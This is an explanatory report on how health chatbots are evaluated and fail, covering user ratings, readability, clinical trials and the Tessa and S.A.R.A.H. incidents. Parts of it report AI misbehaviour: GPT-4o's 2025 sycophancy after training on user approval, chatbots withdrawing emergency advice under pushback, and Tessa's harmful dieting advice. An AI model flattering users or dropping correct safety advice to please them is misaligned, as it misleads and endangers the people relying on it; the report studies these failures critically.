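Readers trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and the differences in their willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance. They also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' replies, some of which were hurried forum posts with typing errors. The clearer writing may have led readers to trust the AI answers more than the content justified.

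If readers used a thumbs-down button on every answer they considered invalid, these figures suggest they would mark down 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the operator would get about 54 complaints, of which six or seven would be about wrong answers. Doctors' answers would attract more complaints than either kind of AI answer, so an operator that went by complaints alone would prefer even the low-accuracy AI answers to the doctors'.

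The study probably overstates how readily people accept a plainly false answer. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers were debatable rather than wrong. The readers weren't ill and couldn't ask follow-up questions. GPT-3 is far weaker than the models of 2026, but better models also write more convincingly, so their remaining mistakes may be just as hard to notice.

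Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a later experiment in which AI explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice. This also supports having clinicians decide which complaints are justified, rather than counting votes.

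But clinicians can be biased too. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know saw no significant difference. Reviewers should therefore judge a disputed answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

### When the right advice is unpopular

Users may also reject a correct answer because it conflicts with the care they are used to. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) studied this among 200 adults at a large institution in Bangalore, from kitchen staff to researchers. Doctors in India often prescribe antibiotics, injections and anti-diarrhoea drugs when guidelines advise against them.

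The first 100 participants compared transcripts from two chatbots on a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis in each case. One then followed the guidelines, which for the cold meant recommending rest, fluids, and paracetamol for a high fever. The other recommended what patients often get in practice, such as five days of antibiotics.

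54% preferred the chatbot that departed from the guidelines, choosing it for at least two of the three illnesses. Raghunath and colleagues describe this as a majority rejecting the correct advice, but a result of 54 out of 100 could easily be due to chance. The difference by education is much clearer. Among people with a degree, 64% preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those who left education by the end of school.

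The winner of a popularity test would therefore depend on who took part. About 57% of raters would prefer the correct chatbot if 80% of them had degrees, but only about 35% would if 20% had degrees. A health service that followed user ratings might give worse advice where its users had the least schooling.

Participants' reasons show why a low rating can be misleading. Several felt that advice to rest wasn't treatment, and one asked why anyone would take time off work to hear it. Some described the chatbot that overprescribed as smarter or more empathetic, although the two conversations were otherwise equivalent. Only two of the 100 participants mentioned that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

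The second group of 100 saw the same overprescribing chatbot next to one that followed the guidelines and added a short explanation. For the cold, the second chatbot explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. This time 85% preferred the correct advice. The effect might be smaller in real use, because the explanation also told participants what was wrong with the other chatbot's advice, and a real user sees only one answer. Participants were also judging someone else's illness. Still, the result suggests that operators should respond to complaints about correct advice by explaining it better rather than changing it.

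### What happens when a model learns from approval

When a model learns directly from ratings, no expert makes that distinction. In April 2025, OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

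The updated model became sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its early assessment, the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI gives no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

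The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

Users then helped expose the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they complained about the model's excessive flattery, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it monitored after the launch. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. User feedback may be the only way to discover harms that no test was designed to find. A user's report also exposed the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa.

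The two kinds of feedback had opposite effects because they contained different information. A thumbs-up shows that one person liked one reply, while a written complaint can describe what is wrong, so a person who reads it can check other replies for the same fault. ChatGPT also had so many users that the pattern became visible within days, whereas a health ministry's chatbot might need months to collect as many complaints.

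Training a health chatbot on user approval could reward the wrong behaviour. Many of the Bangalore participants would have given a thumbs-up to an answer recommending antibiotics for a cold. A woman who wants to hear that her blurry vision is only tiredness may prefer a chatbot that agrees with her. Mittal and colleagues' simulations showed that chatbots already give way under such pressure. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

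*User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of the commercial chatbot SimSimi, warns that chatbots that learn new information from users could themselves become a source of misinformation. An operator can avoid this by using users' messages to help decide which subjects experts work on, but never adding those messages to the library as facts.

### Whether acting on complaints improves the answers

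Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) make the best recent case for feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took complaints from real conversations with general chatbots and had a model revise each disputed reply twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model judged whether the revisions addressed the complaint.

| Model that revised the reply | Problem fixed without the complaint | Problem fixed with the complaint |
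|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Users had therefore noticed problems that the models often couldn't find on their own. Before this test, the team had a model remove complaints that reflected only one person's preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Only 48% of the complaints were relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

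An LLM judge may fail to recognise the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the revision that used the complaint solved the problem, and asked a judge which revision was better. It chose that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. They think this explains why earlier research found feedback less useful. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that training on the content of complaints helped with short questions but not with long, complex ones. An operator that relies on an LLM judge to approve repairs could therefore reject good ones.

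The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the model used to judge whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was good (0.81) in a separate test on errors that the researchers had planted. In that test, complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%, but the complaints were always justified. In real conversations, a fix counted as successful if it addressed what the user had said, so accepting a mistaken complaint could also count as a success. That would matter more in health than in most of the conversations studied.

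No one appears to have published figures comparing a deployed health chatbot's accuracy before and after it was updated in response to user feedback. UPAL's average rating hardly changed despite the updates, going from 3.37 out of 5 in 2022 to 3.43 in 2023 and 3.31 in 2024. Sessions that a doctor or nurse took over scored above 4 every year. Min and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have raised parents' expectations in the meantime, so the flat ratings don't show that the updates failed. The team also couldn't check what happened to the children, because it had chosen not to collect names or identity numbers.

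CataractBot comes closest, but it improved after corrections from experts rather than ratings from patients. To measure the effect of user feedback, an operator could have clinicians grade the chatbot's answers to the same set of real questions before and after a round of changes. The set should include questions whose answers drew no complaints. If only the answers that drew complaints improve, errors that users didn't mark, like the 40 in the worked example, probably remain.

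### Asking users what they can know

An operator can also get better feedback by asking people about things they can reliably report, such as whether they understood what to do, whether the phone number worked and whether the clinic was open. When people answer a question like "Was this useful?", they may be judging something they don't understand.

A few days later, users may also know whether a doctor or nurse gave them different advice. UPAL's team plans to send parents follow-up messages after a child's assessment or discharge, and these could include that question. Suppose 58% of the users in the worked example later see a provider, as in KFF's poll, and 20% of them reply to the message. If providers contradict every wrong answer and 2% of the right ones, the operator would receive about eight reports of conflicting advice, six of them about wrong answers. Ratings would uncover more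 errors, 10 in total, but clinicians would have to read 105 reports instead of eight.

The question works less well where doctors don't follow the guidelines. Raghunath and colleagues cite a study of 13 Indian hospitals in which up to 45% of prescriptions didn't follow standard recommendations. If providers contradicted 45% of the chatbot's right answers, there would be about 56 reports, including the same six errors, and most of the others would come from providers wrongly contradicting the chatbot.

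## Whether people understand the answers and act on them safely

An answer that passes every accuracy check can still do harm if the person misreads it or doesn't act on it. Operators often start with plain language because software can instantly score how easy a text is to read.

### What a readability score leaves out

The usual score is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader must have reached to follow a text. Researchers derived it in 1975 from reading tests on US Navy personnel:

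grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) - 15.59

Long sentences and long words both raise the grade. Here are three ways of answering a pregnant woman who asks about headaches.

| Answer | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Headaches are common during pregnancy, but severe headache accompanied by visual disturbance necessitates immediate medical assessment." | 16 | 2.50 | 20.2 |
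| "Headaches are common in pregnancy. But if yours is bad and your sight is blurry, go to a hospital now." | 10 | 1.35 | 4.2 |
| "Headaches are common in pregnancy. Try to rest and drink more water." | 6 | 1.42 | 3.5 |

The dense sentence has 16 words and 40 syllables, so its grade level is 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × 2.5 - 15.59, or about 20. That corresponds to eight years of study after high school. The plain version keeps the warning and is at about a fourth-grade level. The answer about rest and water has the best score, but it leaves out the warning that a woman with pre-eclampsia needs. A developer who told a model to write more simply and then checked only the score would accept that answer.

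The formula also doesn't account for meaning. It counts "sepsis" and "doctor" the same because each has two syllables, although many people don't know what sepsis is. Shuffling the words of a sentence doesn't change its grade. The constants come from English texts, so the result means little for Hindi or Assamese.

An expert has to compare every simplified text with the original and check that each exception, number and instruction is still there. Staff can then show the simplified text to people who resemble the chatbot's users and ask what they would do next. If the correct step is to go to a hospital and 27 out of 30 people say they would, the wording still didn't work for the other three.

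### Accurate answers that are hard to read

*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, a 2026 study by Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues, measured the readability and accuracy of chatbots' answers. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical and several other cancers. In February 2025 the researchers held two conversations with each of four chatbots, posing as a 22-year-old man or woman. They asked 21 to 24 questions per conversation, based on popular Google searches and a scale psychologists use to measure belief in vaccine conspiracies.

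| Chatbot | Average words per answer | Average grade (range) | Average reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 436 | 10.7 (6.0 to 14.9) | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 510 | 11.3 (7.0 to 14.7) | 43.7 |
| Docus, a health chatbot | 159 | 12.2 (8.9 to 15.5) | 40.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 188 | 13.2 (7.7 to 17.8) | 32.5 |

Reading ease combines the same two measurements into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text. Laily and colleagues wanted answers for a general audience to have a grade level of 8 or lower and a reading ease of at least 50. No chatbot's average met either limit, and the *BMJ Open* audit rated chatbots' answers as suited to college graduates.

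The ranges matter more to an operator than the averages, because each chatbot gave some answers that were far harder to read than its usual ones. The grade also doesn't measure length. ChatGPT has the best grade in the table, but its answers were nearly three times as long as those from Docus.

The researchers found no invented sources or wrong figures, but a few links were irrelevant. ChatGPT cited a page about feminising hormone therapy to support an answer on vaccine safety, and Docus cited a study of the measles vaccine.

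A more serious weakness appeared when Laily and colleagues asked whether someone who had had a life-threatening allergic reaction to the HPV vaccine should get it. US guidance rules out further doses for such people. They report that no chatbot directly advised against vaccination and that all of them recommended seeing a professional, though this isn't quite consistent with a Docus answer they quote, which says that such people "should not continue with the vaccine series". An answer that only refers the person to a doctor is safe only if they go, because it doesn't tell them the rule. The study had only two conversations per chatbot and used models from early 2025, so it can't show how often current chatbots leave out such a rule.

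Adding every exception can also make an answer harder to understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The laypeople averaged about 25 years old and half were studying for a degree, so the conflict between completeness and clarity may be greater for people with less schooling. An operator can reduce it by opening with the action to take and putting the exceptions directly after it, instead of deleting them.

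### Questions that are short, misspelled or in two languages

Misunderstanding can also start with the question. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a 2026 pilot trial, one mother asked at what stage of pregnancy headaches go away, which implies that the headaches are harmless. A chatbot that simply named a month would confirm that assumption, and its answer might still pass an accuracy check.

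Informal writing may make such mistakes more likely. Models missed more than a third of the emergencies in *Script Gap*, where most of the Hindi messages were in Roman letters.

Some operators design their chatbots from the start for people who mix languages. *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health, developed with 30 women from a college in Lahore, Pakistan. The women wanted to write as they do to friends, in a mix of English and Urdu typed in Roman letters. The chatbot identifies the language of each message and answers from a library that a gynaecologist helped select.

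Thirteen women in Lahore used the chatbot for two weeks and sent 403 messages. They often checked its answers with other people or on Google, unlike most chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey. They knew that researchers would interview them, which may have made them more careful. Thirteen people are also too few to show whether the language support improved understanding.

An operator can test whether phrasing changes the chatbot's advice by writing each test question in full, in a few words, with misspellings, and in each mix of languages its users write. Clinicians then count how often the recommended action changes even though the person's condition is the same.

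### Asking for context before answering

Even a correctly spelled message can leave out the detail that decides the answer. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, and Google researchers tried to make a chatbot do the same. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies in which 163 people discussed their own health questions with a chatbot.

Ten people first compared a version of the chatbot that answered at once with one that asked at least four questions first. Eight preferred the one that asked questions first. In the next study, the model gave long answers with its questions scattered through them, and only one person in ten replied to the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one had thought they were rhetorical. The team then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation.

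The final study compared this "Wayfinding AI" with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was built on. All 130 participants used both, in random order. 87.7% of the Wayfinding AI's first replies included a request for a specific detail, compared with 8.0% of the ordinary model's. People found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation, but showed no clear preference when asked which they would choose for a future question. The study measured only opinions, and the two chatbots differed in layout as well as behaviour, so it's unclear which change people liked.

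*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google experiment, tested whether a chatbot is more accurate when it asks the user questions. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to chat with Gemini 2.0 Flash under one of five sets of instructions. One set let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four made the model interview the user before giving its final list of possible diagnoses. Two of those had it ask the questions medical students learn, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and two let it choose its own questions.

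Some participants had also received a diagnosis from a clinician, which the researchers compared with the model's five most likely diagnoses. Accuracy was on average 28% higher with an interview than without one. The model's list included the clinician's diagnosis 77.5% of the time with the standard medical questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

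Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that asking questions helps the model. But only 1,228 participants, or 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis, and they may differ from the rest. The researchers also scored only the model's list, not what users understood or did.

A chatbot's follow-up questions can be dangerous when they delay urgent advice. If a woman reports "headache and blurry vision", the chatbot should first tell her to seek care if she is pregnant or has recently given birth, then ask for details.

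### When people and models work together

The clearest evidence on how people use a chatbot's advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an experiment led by the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose a healthcare service, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

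The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups consulted an LLM, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

The models also answered the same questions without any participants, working from the full text of each scenario.

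| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right service alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If the LLM users named one in a third of cases, the control group's rate would be about 47%.

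When given the full scenario, the models could identify a relevant condition in 95 out of 100 cases. In about 26 of those 95, no relevant condition came up in the conversation with the participant. In at least 34 more, one did come up, but the participant left it out of the final answer.

Incomplete messages explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the models' answers. Two people sent the model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

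Participants then struggled to pick the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their selection was only slightly better than a random pick from the model's suggestions. This limits what Breda and colleagues' interviews can achieve, because a list of five diagnoses that includes the right one is of little use to someone who can't tell which it is.

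Choosing the right service matters more for safety than naming the condition. Participants chose correctly in 43.0% of cases overall, with no measurable difference between LLM users and the control group, who used web search. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on their own, so even people who followed their advice perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place.

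The experiment also casts doubt on two cheaper kinds of test. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, the simulated patients identified the right condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Simulated users can still expose faults, as they did when Mittal and colleagues' chatbots withdrew emergency advice, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many people will act safely.

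Participants were paid £2.25 to deal with an invented illness. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to read carefully. Most of the conditions were common, and a web search works well for those.

The models are also two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Tests without participants give some reason for optimism. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports that five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged urgency correctly 70.1% of the time when messages read like a patient's, compared with 63.6% in an exam format. But researchers wrote those messages, so the tests didn't include patients who forget symptoms or misread replies. Newer models also ask for missing details more often, which should make them more likely to mention the right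 condition. Whether people now choose better among the suggestions remains untested.

### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

General models gave Bean's participants several possibilities to weigh. A chatbot with a narrower purpose can steer people towards one action, such as making an appointment, and researchers can then check whether they take it.

Rosie, a University of Maryland app for new mothers, answers each question with the passage that fits it best and a link to the source. Its team collected about 73,000 passages from 60 vetted sources, including government agencies and hospitals, and wrote 350 more questions and answers after meeting with mothers. If Rosie detects a possible emergency, it sends hotline numbers and alerts the team, and a social worker contacts the mother within 24 hours.

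*Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* (Nguyen, Aparicio and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-month pilot trial with 29 pregnant women and new mothers of colour. Fifteen got Rosie and 14 got a children's book every month. Depression scores fell in both groups. The fall was statistically significant only among Rosie's users, but this doesn't show that Rosie helped, because the difference between the groups was not significant. One of 11 babies in the Rosie group went to an emergency room, compared with three of 13 in the other group. If Rosie had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour in more than a third of such trials.

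Nguyen and colleagues designed the pilot to prepare for a larger trial and don't claim an effect. They would need about 100 mothers in each group to reliably detect a difference as large as 23% versus 9%. They would also have to find out which visits were necessary, because fewer emergency visits are good only if the babies kept at home had something minor, such as a mild cold, and didn't need a doctor.

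In the pilot, 13 of the 15 mothers used Rosie at least weekly, though the team paid them to do so and offered the most active users a tablet. Twelve were dissatisfied with some answers, even though the text came from vetted sources. In the Spanish-language pilot, anxiety scores among 15 mothers who used Rosie fell by 2.0 points on average, while the change in their depression scores could easily be due to chance. A fall over time in one group may only mean that life with a new baby was getting easier.

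Vaccination is a clearer action for researchers to count. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested an LLM-based chatbot in Shanghai and Anhui Province, where most parents have to pay for the vaccine. They randomly assigned 180 school classes, so parents in the same class got the same treatment. Parents in 90 classes could use the chatbot for two weeks, while those in the other 90 received only the usual local vaccination promotion. The analysis covers 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15.

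| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or appointment made | 7.1% (92 of 1,294) | 1.8% (25 of 1,377) |
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% (17) | 0.1% (1) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Knowledge score out of 10, before and after | 6.3 to 7.1 | 6.1 to 6.2 |
| Parent willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3% to 70.9% | 72.1% to 68.1% |

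For every 19 parents who were offered the chatbot, one more vaccinated a daughter or made an appointment than without it. Even if none of the 633 people lost to follow-up had acted, the rates would still be 5.7% with the chatbot and 1.5% without it. But most of the 92 parents who acted had only made an appointment, and the two-week follow-up was too short to show how many kept it.

Parents with the chatbot acted more often, even though willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups. Confidence in the vaccine rose by 5.1 percentage points with the chatbot and by 2.5 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly three-quarters of the parents were willing to vaccinate at the start. The chatbot may therefore have helped more by prompting parents to act and giving them practical details than by persuading them, since they often asked about cost, booking and availability.

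The trial's comparison group received very little, so the result shows that offering this chatbot works better than usual practice. A third group given the same facts in an ordinary public health leaflet, with the same reminder to read it, would have shown whether the conversation itself made a difference.

### Knowledge, intention, behaviour and health

These trials show that an operator can't assume one kind of improvement leads to the next. Parents in China learned a little and acted more, but their intentions didn't change. People can also understand correct advice and still not want it, like the participants in Bangalore who preferred antibiotics for a cold.

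| Trial | Knowledge | Intention | Behaviour | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Fewer relevant conditions named than in the control group | Right service chosen about equally often | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | Up by 0.7 points out of 10 compared with usual promotion | No clear difference | More consultations and appointments | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Use of the app | No significant difference |

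Much of the other research on self-triage measures what people intend to do, not what they do, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. Even a large study can have this limitation. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions in 2025 on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. It compares a fixed questionnaire with a conversation run by an LLM, but it measures care-seeking only by what users said they intended to do. Users also chose the format themselves, so people who were more worried, or more at ease with technology, may have favoured one of them.

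### Whether any trial isolates what makes an answer safer

The Rosie chatbot combined vetted sources with emergency alerts, a social worker and payment for regular use. Hou and colleagues compared a complete chatbot with no chatbot. Even if the effect in such a trial is large, an operator can't tell from it whether to spend its money on experts, plain wording or reminders. To find out, researchers have to change one feature and keep everything else the same.

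Google's recent experiments come closest. Breda and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did the same with people about to see a doctor. All participants used Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same app. Some got a version with minimal instructions, and others got one that gathered details, explained what to expect, and built a list of questions for the doctor.

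Of the patients who used the structured version, 73.8% felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the minimal one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of completed conversations with the structured version as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% with the minimal one, and they rated both versions as very safe. The clinicians' ratings were not significantly related to the patients' ratings, which is another reason not to judge quality by user satisfaction.

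Only 802 of the 5,960 people assigned to a version had a conversation that the study counted, and a follow-up survey two weeks later covered 95 conversations. The study excluded pregnant women and people with known mental health disorders. It supports using structured conversations to help people prepare, but people who feel prepared may still not get the right care.

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording in the same way. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) randomly assigned people to five conditions to test how warnings about an LLM's errors affect them. Everyone saw standardised conversations, so differences between the model's answers couldn't confuse the result. The study measured their trust and their confidence in deciding when to rely on the answer, but a warning can change both without changing what people do.

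None of these trials measures how expert vetting or plain wording alone affects the number of people who come to harm. A cheap first step would be to repeat Bean and colleagues' experiment with three versions of one current model: an ordinary version, one that uses plain wording and one that answers only from vetted documents. Researchers would need about 800 responses for each version to reliably detect a rise in correct choices from 43% to 50%.

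Showing that fewer people come to harm would take a much larger trial with real users. Researchers could randomly assign each new user to one of four versions of the same chatbot, with or without plain wording and with or without vetted documents. Clinicians who didn't know which version each person had used would identify the emergencies, including those the chatbot missed. They would then check hospital records or phone the users to learn whether they reached care in time. They would also have to count unnecessary visits, because a chatbot could avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital.

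Suppose 2% of users have an emergency and 15% of those reach care too late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, researchers would need about 680 emergencies with plain wording and 680 without, or roughly 68,000 users in total. They could test the vetted documents on the same users if neither measure changes the other's effect. The Indian maternal health platform gains 1,500 to 3,000 new users a month, so recruitment there would take two to four years. The askNivi service in Assam had enrolled three times the required number of users by August 2025, all of them women, so a trial of this size is realistic for a large operator.

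The operator would have to keep the four versions unchanged for that long, because a result applies only to the software that people used. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa did well in a trial, but a later change to its software led it to give harmful advice.

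## When the operator or its official source is the origin of the error

Operators can cause errors themselves by letting their software change unnoticed, launching a chatbot with old information, or relying on an official source that is wrong. Three well-known services had these problems despite using different safeguards. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa used prewritten replies, and the World Health Organization's S.A.R.A.H. used a general model with limits on what it could discuss. The US government's America.gov promises answers from official sources only. In all three cases, people outside the organisation made the problem public.

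### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and other universities built Tessa as a rule-based chatbot, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, says in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for people at risk of eating disorders. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the researchers tested this version in a six-month clinical trial before NEDA put it on its website in February 2022.

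Later that year Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, upgraded its software. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose replies that nobody had approved. The trial had tested a version that couldn't do this, so its results no longer applied to the chatbot on NEDA's website.

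In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested "healthy eating habits" and, when she asked for details, told her that she could lose one to two pounds (0.5 to 0.9 kg) a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This advice might have passed a fact check, because many weight-loss programmes give similar advice, but it is dangerous for someone whose illness worsens with weight loss. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

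The charity, the supplier and the researchers disagree about how this happened, and about two earlier incidents.

| Event | NEDA | Cass | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 upgrade | Nobody told the charity, and it would have refused | NEDA's contract covered the change | They designed a chatbot that couldn't compose replies |
| October 2022: Tessa recommends "healthy" snacks instead of chips | Passed on the complaint | The text was prewritten, not generated | They didn't write it, and it wasn't in their program |
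| Early 2023: a generated answer breaks NEDA's guidelines | Its chief executive doesn't know which incident Cass means | NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it at once | No account given |

NEDA and Cass could both be right about the upgrade if the contract let Cass improve its software without describing each improvement. The October complaint is more relevant to the view that experts should approve every answer. Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder association, complained that the snack advice encouraged a dieting mentality. If Cass is right that the advice was prewritten, a fixed set of replies didn't protect users. Either the people who approved the replies missed the problem, or someone added the advice without their approval.

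Reviewers also have to read whole conversations, because "Great, keep it up!" suits a user who has described a good day but not one who has just described skipping meals.

### Keeping control of a supplier

A contract could have prevented much of the dispute over Tessa. For a health chatbot, it should include at least these terms:

1. The supplier describes every change to the software, the model or the replies in writing, and a named person at the operator approves it before it reaches the public.
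2. The operator can test each new version on a private copy first.
3. The supplier keeps the previous version ready, so that the operator can return to it the same day.
4. Both sides keep a dated record of every reply that anyone adds or alters, with the name of the person responsible.
5. The operator can switch the chatbot off without asking the supplier.

The record of replies would have shown who wrote the snack advice. With the previous version, NEDA could have avoided closing the service altogether, but it would first have had to remove any unapproved replies from that version.

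An operator can't tell from a contract whether the supplier is keeping to it. For a rule-based chatbot, the operator can use simple software to compare each outgoing message with the approved list, block anything that isn't on it and alert staff. This check would have stopped Tessa's first generated sentence, but it would have missed the snack advice if that text was on the list. The operator has to run the check itself, because a supplier that changes the chatbot could also change the check.

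When a model composes the replies, the operator has no approved list to compare them with and has to retest the chatbot after every change. Suppose a new version gives dieting advice in one out of 20 conversations about food or weight. A test of 60 such conversations would have about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. The test would also have to include follow-up questions, because Tessa's worst advice came only after Maxwell asked for details.

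Complaints should lead to retests too. Cass quickly removed the snack advice after Ostroff complained, and Rauws says the company dealt promptly with the generated answer in early 2023. But removing one bad answer doesn't stop a generative feature from composing another. If Rauws's account is accurate, the second complaint showed months before Maxwell's test that the feature could break NEDA's guidelines. Staff could then have switched it off until someone had tested it more widely.

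Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa performed really well in most cases, displayed disclaimers and encouraged users to see their healthcare provider. Tessa may well have helped many people, but performing well in "most cases" is a low standard for a service whose users include people with a life-threatening illness. A user who trusts the charity has little reason to ignore the calorie limits its chatbot recommends.

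Withdrawing a chatbot can also leave people without help. When NEDA promoted Tessa, it was closing a helpline that had run for more than 20 years. Its chief executive later said that these were separate decisions and that NEDA never meant to suggest Tessa could replace human contact. Even so, once Tessa was withdrawn, people who had relied on either service had to look elsewhere. NEDA still offered an online screening tool and a map of resources. Before launch, an operator should prepare a replacement that doesn't depend on the chatbot's software, such as a staffed phone number and a page of approved text.

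### Old information behind a warning

S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health) gave wrong answers even without an unapproved upgrade. WHO launched it on 2 April 2024 as an avatar that talked with people in eight languages about subjects such as tobacco, mental health and healthy eating. Nix (2024) reports in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* that it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021.

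When someone asked whether US regulators had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, S.A.R.A.H. answered that it was still in clinical trials. The regulators had approved it in January 2023, 15 months before S.A.R.A.H. launched. WHO had also programmed the chatbot not to discuss specific drugs, but that restriction failed here.

When a user asked whether hepatitis deaths were increasing, S.A.R.A.H. gave no details from a recent WHO report until the user told it to check the agency's website. It also had no answer to a question about where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC.

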